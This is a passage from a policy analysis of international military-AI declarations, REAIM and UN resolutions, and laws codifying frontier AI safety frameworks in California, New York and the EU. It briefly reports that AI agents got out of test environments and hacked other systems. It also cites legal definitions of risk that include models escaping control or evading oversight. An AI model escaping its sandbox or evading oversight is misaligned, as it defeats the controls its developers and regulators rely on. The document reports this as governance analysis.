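The testing measure contains the clearest borrowed wording. Both texts require that changes to a system not degrade its "critical safety features". The directive applies this requirement when engineers modify a weapon, and the declaration applies it when software keeps learning after the military starts using it. Because the United States wrote both texts, the shared phrase is not evidence that the directive influenced other governments.

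The senior review hardly spread when the Pentagon published it. The declaration later brought it to dozens of governments as a sentence about oversight. This made it easier to endorse, but a defence ministry that wanted to set up a review would still need the Pentagon's directive for instructions.

### What changed between February and November

The February draft had twelve points, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* lists. The State Department removed one, on nuclear weapons, and moved another, on future discussions, into a separate list of commitments. It also reworded most of the rest:

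| Subject | February draft | November text |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans stay in control of decisions about their use | Removed |
| Principles | States "adopt, publish, and implement" them | Military organisations "adopt and implement" them |
| Human judgment | "Appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | "Appropriate care" |
| Senior oversight | Covers "all" high-consequence capabilities | The word "all" is gone |
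| Switching off | Systems must have this ability | The ability is an example of a safeguard |
| Auditing | Methods and data are auditable | They are auditable by the state's own "relevant defense personnel" |
| Exports | Endorsers discuss how the practices apply to them | Removed |
| Training | Users understand a system's limits | Adds automation bias |

The nuclear clause was the most prominent part of the draft. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called it "a cardinal proposal". *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* described it as the draft's one significant innovation, although the United States, Britain and France had already made the same commitment together at a 2022 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

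Palayer and Bruun report that some states objected to the clause because they thought it legitimised nuclear weapons. Saying that humans must control the decision to use these weapons implies that humans may sometimes use them. This explanation fits the November list, which included Austria and Ireland, both parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

The three Western nuclear powers lost little by the removal because their 2022 commitment still stood, but the United States lost a chance to persuade many other states to support it. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged the government to seek agreement on the nuclear norms it had removed. That has become harder. When the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 in 2025, on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed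 state voted against it or abstained, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). A first publisher that foresees such a dispute can put the contested clause in a separate text from the start, so that states can reject it and still endorse the rest.

The other deletions attracted less attention, and nobody has reported the reasons for them. The removal of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is surprising, since American diplomats had long argued for that phrase over "human control". Leaving out both terms may have been the easiest way to avoid the dispute.

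The duty to publish also became weaker. Under the February draft, each state would have published its principles for military AI. Endorsers of the final text promise to make their commitment public and to "release appropriate information" about how they carry it out, but each decides for itself what is appropriate. The new wording on auditing is weaker too, since Steene and Jenks explain that it does not require a state to let anyone outside its defence establishment examine its systems.

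Suppose a country wants to buy an attack drone that nobody can recall after launch. The February draft would have counted against the purchase, because it called for the ability to disengage or deactivate every system. Under the November text, the country could argue that a short range and a small warhead are appropriate safeguards. The Pentagon might well accept that argument for some of its own missiles, so the change may have suited American officials as much as the governments whose endorsements they wanted.

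One small edit does look like the result of talks with allies. The February draft called for "deliberate steps" against unintended bias, the wording of the Pentagon's 2020 principles. The November text changed this to "proactive steps", the wording of NATO's 2021 principles.

Palayer and Bruun conclude that limited support for the first version prompted revisions meant to win more. The timing fits, since the United States announced no endorsers for the draft and 32 when it was ready to release the new text. But American diplomats also had almost nine months to lobby, and Harris announced the figure in London during a week when many governments were there for a summit on AI safety. Only the edit to the nuclear clause has been reported as a response to an objection. Some edits were additions, such as a new sentence in the measure on legal reviews under which states should consider how AI could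 improve the protection of civilians.

### What endorsers had to do afterwards

An endorsing state promises to implement the measures, publicise its commitment, support other efforts towards responsible use, keep talking to fellow endorsers, refine the measures or add new ones, and promote them to other countries. The declaration has no deadline, no standard form for reporting and no body to check what states have done.

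The first meeting took place on 19 and 20 March 2024 at the University of Maryland. Akin's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) reports 161 participants from 60 countries. Only 54 states had endorsed the declaration by then, so at least six countries attended without having endorsed it. Letting them attend is a sensible way to recruit, because a hesitant government can learn what membership involves before it commits.

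The endorsers planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. The assurance group covers testing, defined uses and the ability of humans to override a system. The accountability group covers training and documentation, and the oversight group covers legal reviews, the role of senior officials and bias. Together they cover nearly all of the declaration's ten measures.

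American officials wanted the meeting to become an annual event, hosted by different endorsers, with workshops and wargames in between. The agenda included the Pentagon's online Responsible AI Toolkit, which is closer than the declaration to something a foreign ministry could use. The State Department official who spoke to Breaking Defense thought even the preparations were useful, because each government had to work out which of its agencies was responsible for military AI.

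It is much harder to find a national policy that changed because of the declaration. Palayer and Bruun's 2024 review describes the working groups but identifies no law, directive or review procedure that a state adopted because it had endorsed. The declaration's influence is especially hard to find among the most capable endorsers because they already had policies of their own. France published a strategy for military AI in 2019, and Australia published a method for ethical AI in defence in 2020. Britain issued JSP 936 a year after endorsing, but as a successor to its own 2022 principles.

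The declaration could have made a visible difference only in countries that had no policy. The State Department official hoped it would help less wealthy states to "get ahead of the issue" before they bought military AI. If Malawi or Liberia now created a review for such purchases, little besides the declaration could explain it. But a policy in a country with little military AI affects very few weapons, at least for now.

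A first publisher could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring each endorser to complete a small task. For example, each might have to name the office responsible and publish, within a year, a page describing its practices before and after endorsing. Some governments would probably decline to sign. The rest would produce records that outsiders could compare, which the phrase "appropriate information" has not guaranteed.

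### REAIM and the UN resolutions

People easily confuse the declaration with two other series of texts. The REAIM summits, an initiative of the Netherlands and South Korea, have each produced their own document. The UN General Assembly has passed resolutions on military AI in general and on autonomous weapons.

| Text | Led by | States in support |
|---|---|---|
| The declaration (2023) | United States | 58 by December 2024 |
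| REAIM "Call to Action" (2023) | Netherlands, South Korea | 57 |
| REAIM "Blueprint for Action" (2024) | South Korea and four co-hosts | 63 |
| REAIM "Pathways to Action" (2026) | Spain as host | 35 at first, later 40 |
| UN resolution 79/239 on military AI (2024) | Netherlands, South Korea | 159 in favour, 2 against, 5 abstaining |
| UN resolution 79/62 on autonomous weapons (2024) | Austria | 166 in favour, 3 against, 15 abstaining |

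The lists have to stay separate because someone who combined them could conclude either that China supports the rules for military AI or that it rejects them. China endorsed the 2023 Call to Action on the day the United States launched the declaration, but it has never endorsed the declaration itself. It attended the 2024 summit but declined to join the Blueprint. On resolution 79/239, it was not among the states that opposed or abstained.

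As with the satellite pledge, the UN totals are larger partly because it is easier for a state to vote for a resolution than to make a commitment. Resolution 79/239 affirms that international law applies to military AI, invites states to share good practices and asks the secretary-general to collect their views. Russia and North Korea voted against it. Russia objected that the text used unclear terms, reflected the views of a non-inclusive group of states and might fragment the talks on autonomous weapons. REAIM's organisers had not invited Russia to either of the first two summits, so the complaint about inclusion had some basis.

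Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that Resolution 79/62 deals only with autonomous weapons and created a new forum to discuss them. 163 states supported a later resolution on the same subject, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Support at the UN has therefore stayed high while support for REAIM has fallen.

Endorsements fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña in February 2026. Of the 85 states that attended, 35 signed at first. RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, counted 40 three weeks later, still fewer than half of those present. The document contains 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". Neither the United States nor China signed, although the United States had supported both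 earlier documents.

Neither government's reasons are clear. In its statement, reproduced by Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation supports human control of weapons and a leading role for the United Nations but does not explain the refusal. The fullest account comes from Jin Liang, the Beijing Daily reporter who attributed China's absence partly to the advantages of early movers. Jin also argues that neither country could verify whether the other was complying, and that both considered the document too general to be worth signing. Jin thinks the United States feared losing its technological lead and preferred to make rules within its own alliances.

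A reporter for a Chinese state newspaper is not a neutral judge of American motives. The last point also fits REAIM badly, because the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain are American allies, which made REAIM much closer to an alliance forum than to a UN committee. The American refusal looks more like part of the wider change in US policy that year.

Other states had their own reasons. Dawn reported that, according to delegates, tension between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the dispute over Greenland in particular. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which states want responsible limits but fear being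 the only ones to accept them.

If the text was too concrete, the organisers could win back signatures by softening it, as the United States did with its declaration in 2023. Softer wording would not help if the cause was the transatlantic dispute. The loss of the United States suggests that politics mattered a good deal, but the wording changed at the same time, so the figures don't show which explanation is right.

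Another possible explanation is that the new UN process drew states away from REAIM. RSIS rejects this because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored both, but the sponsors may see the two as complementary while a busy foreign ministry elsewhere decides that one is enough. UNIDIR (2026) described REAIM as at an inflection point and called for more coherence as the UN's work grows. A second resolution, 80/58, provided for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026. In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) treat the UN discussions as a new forum for making norms, but they doubt progress will be straightforward because the great powers are reluctant to make norms jointly.

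### A coalition or a way to avoid a treaty?

Supporters see the declaration as an agreement on what was achievable. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University called it "incredibly significant" in CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails* and thought it could offer a practical path towards a binding agreement. The State Department argued more modestly that governments, which had disagreed about autonomous weapons for a decade, did not need to settle that dispute before agreeing to test their software and train their staff. Most military AI is not a weapon, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not apply to much of it.

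Critics think the declaration was meant to take the place of a treaty. The Stop Killer Robots representative who accused the United States of undermining the treaty effort also called the declaration "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years". The argument is that governments have limited time and political attention, and that once they have signed something about responsible military AI, they can tell voters they have acted, which weakens the pressure for binding rules. A voluntary text also implies that existing law is adequate, which is what the United States had been arguing in Geneva.

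The timing gives critics some support. On 17 November 2023, four days after the State Department named its 46 endorsers, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to discuss elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch blamed a handful of military powers, which had repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations. Even CNAS, a sympathetic observer, saw a connection, describing the declaration as an American attempt "to set the tone for the debate" in the face of calls for an international regime.

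But the United States had opposed a binding treaty for years before 2023, and under the consensus rule it could block one without offering an alternative. Russia, which never endorsed the declaration, could do the same. In September 2026 the director of Stop Killer Robots accused both countries and their allies of trying to weaken the text under discussion, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The November conference then ended in more talks and no firm commitment, Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. The result would likely have been the same without the declaration.

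The critics' argument therefore depends on what the other endorsers did after signing, and Austria, the best-documented example, counts against it. Austria proposed negotiations on a binding instrument in 2018, with Brazil and Chile. It endorsed the declaration in 2023 and agreed to help chair a working group in March 2024. In April it hosted a conference on autonomous weapons that drew representatives of 144 countries, and in the autumn it introduced resolution 79/62. Liberia, another endorser, belongs to the Economic Community of West African States, whose members called for urgent treaty negotiations, also in April 2024. Neither country treated its signature as a substitute for a treaty. However, Austria was already committed to a treaty, and the governments most likely to lose interest are those that were undecided.

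A researcher could test this by comparing each endorser's position on a treaty before and after it endorsed the declaration with the positions of similar states that did not endorse it. If, among states that were undecided beforehand, endorsers moved away from a treaty more often than non-endorsers, the declaration probably drew some support away from a treaty. If endorsers moved towards a treaty at the same rate or faster, Kahn's view would be more plausible. Speeches in Geneva would help explain any difference, especially if delegates cited the declaration as a reason not to negotiate.

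Internal papers from 2022 and 2023 could show whether American officials wanted the declaration to weaken the case for a treaty, to secure agreement on testing and oversight, or both. American conduct in November 2026 is weaker evidence of their intentions, since a different administration was in office by then.

Supporters also need evidence that practices changed. If the declaration built a working coalition, some endorsers should by now have published reviews, testing rules or training requirements they did not have in 2023, and the working groups should have produced guidance that ministries use. If it was mainly a diplomatic shield, the signatures would probably remain, but the meetings would lapse once the United States no longer needed them.

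## Moving from voluntary text to binding rule

Nobody can enforce an endorsement of the declaration, and at first AI companies could rewrite their frameworks at will. Codification, which turns a voluntary or internal practice into a legal requirement, limits that freedom. It has gone furthest with frontier safety frameworks. California has required the largest developers to publish one since January 2026, New York will do so from January 2027, and the European Union asks for something similar in a code of practice. In June 2026, a US Senate committee voted to write the Pentagon's senior review into law.

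### Four degrees of compulsion

Lawmakers can take up a published practice more or less forcefully, and the first publisher's influence changes accordingly:

| What the law requires | What each company still decides | What lawmakers take from the first publisher |
|---|---|---|
| A policy must exist | Everything in it | The idea of such a document |
| The policy must cover certain subjects | What to promise on each subject | The headings |
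| The company must comply with its policy | How strict the promises are and when to change them | The headings, and a text that now binds its author |
| The company must meet thresholds or use safeguards set by law | How to meet them | Tested numbers and methods, if lawmakers want them |

Suppose a company's policy says that it will not release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until its filters can block such requests. Tests show that a new model could help, the filters are unfinished, and a rival is about to release something similar. If the law requires only that a policy exist, or that it cover certain subjects, the company can release the model and risk only embarrassment. If the law requires the company to follow its policy, the release is illegal, but the company may be able to rewrite the policy first unless the law itself sets the threshold for release.

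The first company to publish has the most influence when lawmakers adopt its headings but let each company decide what to promise, because its rivals must then set out their own promises under those headings. If lawmakers set thresholds themselves, other companies, academics and campaigners will argue over every number. A legal duty to comply is also hardest on the companies that made the most precise promises. A company that promised to test every three months breaks the law if it tests after four, while one that promised to test "regularly" is unlikely to be found in breach. This gives companies a reason to hesitate before publishing.

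### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. A year earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have prohibited the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers general-purpose models whose training takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties fall on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects:

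- national, international and industry standards;
- thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- safeguards that follow from the test results;
- review of the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- assessment by third parties;
- updates to the framework;
- security of unreleased model weights;
- critical safety incidents;
- internal governance;
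- risks from its own use of its models, including a model that gets around oversight.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with certain weapons, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

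SB 53 therefore requires companies to have a policy covering ten subjects and to follow it, but lets them set the thresholds. Most of the ten subjects have counterparts in METR's nine elements of a framework. The biggest omission is a condition for halting development, which most of the companies' own policies included. The act also does not require companies to explain how testers bring out a model's full abilities. It requires less on these two points than many companies had already published, but more on third-party assessment and internal governance, where Stelling and colleagues had found the companies weakest.

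The act's definition of catastrophic risk closely resembles Anthropic's first policy. It excludes information from a model if the public can already get it, in similar form, from a source "other than a foundation model". Anthropic had likewise left other companies' models out of its comparison. The drafters could have arrived at this independently, but the act itself contains better evidence that the companies influenced the law. In it, the legislature declared that major developers had already made publishing frameworks "an industry best practice", and that their reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

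A large developer must keep publishing after it releases its first framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. With each new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The Pentagon has never disclosed as much about an individual weapon. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

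Companies may make the redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. Unlike the Pentagon, which has no comparable duty, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither rule applies to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only large developers can be fined for a false statement, a missing document, an unreported incident or a breach of their own framework, at up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty.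 A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but does not face this fine.

The act does not prevent a company from weakening its framework. The company with the unfinished filters could lower its standard on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework almost a month later. Its report on the model would still have to summarise the risk assessment, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

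### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York took much of its wording from California's finished law, but not the idea of regulating frontier models. Its legislature had already passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53.

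When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had agreed on changes with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that the changes replaced much of the text with California's. The official statement on the law, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, described it as building on California's framework.

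The final version of New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amendments adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

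New York's law still differs from California's in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and the state exempts some academic work, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The most important difference may be that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to write rules under the act, so it could add detailed requirements without new legislation.

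### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and President Trump and members of Congress have sought such an override. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). But an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month.

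In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft House bill. For three years, it would stop states from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the draft would also require audits of the leading companies twice a year, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

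Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

Federal rules that override state laws could be stricter than the laws they replace. Regular audits would go beyond anything in SB 53, and a power to block models would take the final decision away from the companies. The risk for the states is that Congress overrides their laws first and replaces them with something vague. The law might then no longer include the first publisher's headings, even though every large company still used them.

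### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian figure.

The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must still meet the duties and show by other means that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

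Much of the safety chapter resembles Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. A signatory writes a safety and security framework, defines risk tiers by what a model can do, allows a safety margin, lists safeguards for each tier and keeps the framework up to date. Unlike SB 53, the chapter also requires a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable to act before going ahead, for example by restricting or withdrawing the model.

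In several respects, the code requires more than most companies had done voluntarily. Signatories must always consider four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few companies' own frameworks covered manipulation. Signatories must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Before putting a model on the market, they send a detailed report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

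The European code requires less public disclosure than California does. Signatories need only publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. This may be why Mistral could sign the code without publishing a full framework. A foreign company looking for a policy to copy will learn more from a Californian disclosure than from a European one.

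Thirteen independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the drafting, and more than a thousand people and organisations contributed. Companies that develop the models had separate workshops with the chairs. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, and order a company to restrict a model or take it off the market. The three regimes compare as follows:

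| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Framework | Public, with redactions | Public | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Usually 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who can demand a stricter framework | Nobody | The Department of Financial Services, if it makes rules to that effect | The Commission |
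| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with annual revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum is $300 million, or 300 times the Californian fine for a single violation. But the size of the fine matters less than who judges the framework, because both a Californian prosecutor and the Commission can examine whether a company kept its promises, but only the Commission can examine whether those promises were good enough.

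The Commission may soon use its new powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If so, the Commission has less power over what companies do before a release than the code suggests.

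### Writing the Pentagon's review into law

Congress had already passed several laws that build on the directive. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) traces them through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. The act for 2024 required the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive. The act for 2025 required the yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 required notice of any waiver. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*, each notice must give, in unclassified form, the reason for the waiver, the weapon and the expected duration. The 2026 act also added legal reviews to the subjects of the yearly reports.

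These laws let Congress monitor the senior review but don't require the Pentagon to have one. If the Pentagon abolished the review, it would have no review to waive and no notices to send. This became a practical concern on 5 June 2026, when Trump ordered the directive rewritten as part of an effort to remove barriers to deploying AI rapidly.

Later that month the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill for 2027 that would write the existing review into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, explains that the bill would also make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and stop them. The weapons would need a fail-safe for manual control, and would have to give operators adequate data and record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a repository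 of failures and near misses.

The bill would also address part of Human Rights Watch's complaint that the directive prohibits nothing. It would ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon and ban the use of lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying*, 2026). The nuclear ban would put into American law a promise that the United States had dropped from the declaration.

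The air-to-air missile that Horowitz thought the directive would allow seems to fail the Senate requirements as Liang summarises them, because nobody can intervene after launch. But the exact wording could still permit it. The committee took substantial parts of its text from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), which requires supervision and a means of intervening only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". If those qualifiers survive, the Pentagon could argue that intervention is not appropriate for a fast missile.

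Kelly's bill uses the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon but restores "human" before "operator", which would settle the argument over whether a machine could count as an operator. The bill also gives the Pentagon's testing director the power to certify unsupervised weapons before they are fielded. The committee makes that office responsible for testing too, but according to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

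Kelly's measure would effectively override Trump's order if it survived, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). It still faces several obstacles. The House committee's version only tells the Pentagon to update the directive, leaving it more discretion. By mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate version had only committee approval, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported that Democrats were still trying on 12 November to remove an unrelated measure on cooperation with Israel. Both chambers must approve a common text, MeriTalk notes, and Trump, who ordered the rewrite, must then sign it.

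If Congress codifies the review by simply requiring the Pentagon to follow its own directive, officials can change the legal requirements by editing the directive. Writing the approvals and tests into the statute itself would prevent this, because only Congress could change them. A foreign ministry could also copy such a statute without having to work out the duties of dozens of Pentagon offices.

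### Disclosure across borders

A company that operates in many countries would prefer to describe its practices once. The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023, and in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework based on it. Companies answer the same questions about how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies.

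Common questions make it easier to compare companies from different countries, and a small developer can answer them without inventing its own framework. But nobody has to take part, and the OECD does not verify the answers. Like SB 53, the OECD framework standardises the headings, but it lacks that law's duty to comply and its penalty for false statements. Its influence on law will depend on whether governments accept a completed report as meeting part of their own requirements.

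Britain has proposed an agreement with wider membership, the "Manchester Compact". On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek it. The Prime Minister's Office listed four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

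The G20 has a clear advantage as a forum because it includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and absences among those four have weakened both REAIM and the declaration. But the G20 works by consensus, so any of them can weaken the text. Britain will also be asking others to accept duties that it has not yet imposed on companies at home. It could make the request more persuasive by publishing a model disclosure rule, with deadlines and a definition of a reportable incident, that other governments could turn into law. Without such a rule, the compact could easily become another list of aims.

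### Do the companies write their own rules?

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers its regulator into serving the industry's interests. A charge of capture looks plausible here because the companies published frameworks, lawmakers made frameworks compulsory, and the companies still choose most of the thresholds. California also softened SB 53 before passing it. An analysis from the California Legislature lists amendments that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excused reasonable statements made in good faith, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The amendments also made assessments of internal use confidential and removed whistleblower protections for contractors.

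Companies had reason to want all of these changes, but so did legislators who needed a signature from the governor who had vetoed SB 1047. It is unclear from the amendments alone whose wishes prevailed. Other provisions are harder to explain as regulatory capture. SB 53 exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties, even though established companies often benefit from rules that burden their smaller rivals. It also protects employees who report dangers and penalizes large developers for misrepresenting their compliance. In Europe, Meta had the same opportunity as its rivals to influence the code and still refused to sign it. Much of the template also came from a nonprofit, METR, rather than from the companies.

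The reply to the charge is that regulators need tested practice to start from. Basumallik and colleagues observe that standards set in law can quickly become outdated and are then hard to adjust. They see the same approach in a 2026 defence provision that requires the Pentagon to develop a framework for assessing AI models without setting performance thresholds. Anyone writing a biological weapons threshold in 2023 would have had little to work from besides the companies' first attempts.

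This is a good argument for borrowing the companies' methods and keeping exact numbers out of statutes. It does not explain why California left out a condition for halting development, since lawmakers had several published examples to copy and could have required one without choosing the threshold. It also does not explain why no Californian official can reject a weak framework, when the Commission can. On the available evidence, the companies supplied the form of the Californian law and kept control of how strict it would be, whether or not they lobbied for that result. The European code borrowed just as much from the companies but left them less control over its strictness.

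Lawmakers who want to borrow a practice from companies without being captured by them can compare each proposed duty with what companies already do. A bill that never asks for more than the typical company has published will mainly affect companies that lag behind. If lawmakers published every draft, with the name of whoever requested each change, outsiders could see whether a clause was weakened at the request of a company, a governor or an engineer who had found that the original did not work.

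## Getting others to believe what is published

A law can require a company to publish a framework, but rivals and foreign governments still have to decide whether the company is as careful as it says. Few of them will limit their own work if they suspect the company ignores its own policy.

### What publication tells an observer

Careless organisations can publish safety practices too. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo summarises the argument that an action requiring no sacrifice reveals nothing about an actor's plans, because actors with good or bad intentions could equally well take it. A framework costs something to write, but not much for a company that spends billions on computing. By December 2025 METR had found accountability clauses in all twelve published frameworks, so an observer could not use such a clause to tell the companies apart.

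A hypothetical example shows how much an observer can learn from a developer's decision to publish a policy or accept outside inspection. Suppose there are 200 developers, 100 careful and 100 careless, so the observer starts out 50 percent confident that any one of them is careful. If 90 careful and 60 careless developers publish a policy, 90 of the 150 publishers are careful, or 60 percent. If 80 careful and 10 careless developers accept outside inspection, 80 of the 90 that accept are careful, or about 89 percent.

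| Act | Careful developers who do it | Careless developers who do it | Chance of being careful, if it does | Chance of being careful, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a policy | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Accept inspection | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

Publishing raises the observer's confidence by only 10 points, but not publishing lowers it by 30. A developer may therefore feel pressure to publish even though publishing earns it little trust. Publishing also adds little to the observer's confidence in a developer that has accepted inspection. If the two choices are otherwise unrelated, a developer that does both has a 92 percent chance of being careful.

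Once a law makes every large developer publish, an observer learns nothing from the fact that a developer published, and their estimate returns to 50 percent. But the content may become more believable, because California can fine a large developer that lies about following its own framework.

The 89 percent figure depends on careless developers refusing inspection because they expect the inspector to catch them. Careless developers have less reason to refuse if the inspector sees only what they choose to show. If 60 of them accepted, only 57 percent of inspected developers would be careful, and such an inspection would be slightly less informative than a published policy.

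### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that shows intent because a less sincere actor would lose too much by doing it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders tie their hands when they make a public threat or promise and expect voters at home to punish them for breaking it. They sink costs when they spend money in advance, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind.

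Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) applied this theory to AI in a brief for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A company can tie its hands by publicly promising to test its models, and sink costs by building expensive testing facilities. The brief also covers two kinds of costly signal that *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* had proposed and tested alongside Fearon's. Instalment costs come later, as when a company agrees to continuing checks on its systems. Reducible costs come at the start, but the sender can recover some of them. For example, a company that pays to make its models easier to interpret may later spend less on finding faults.

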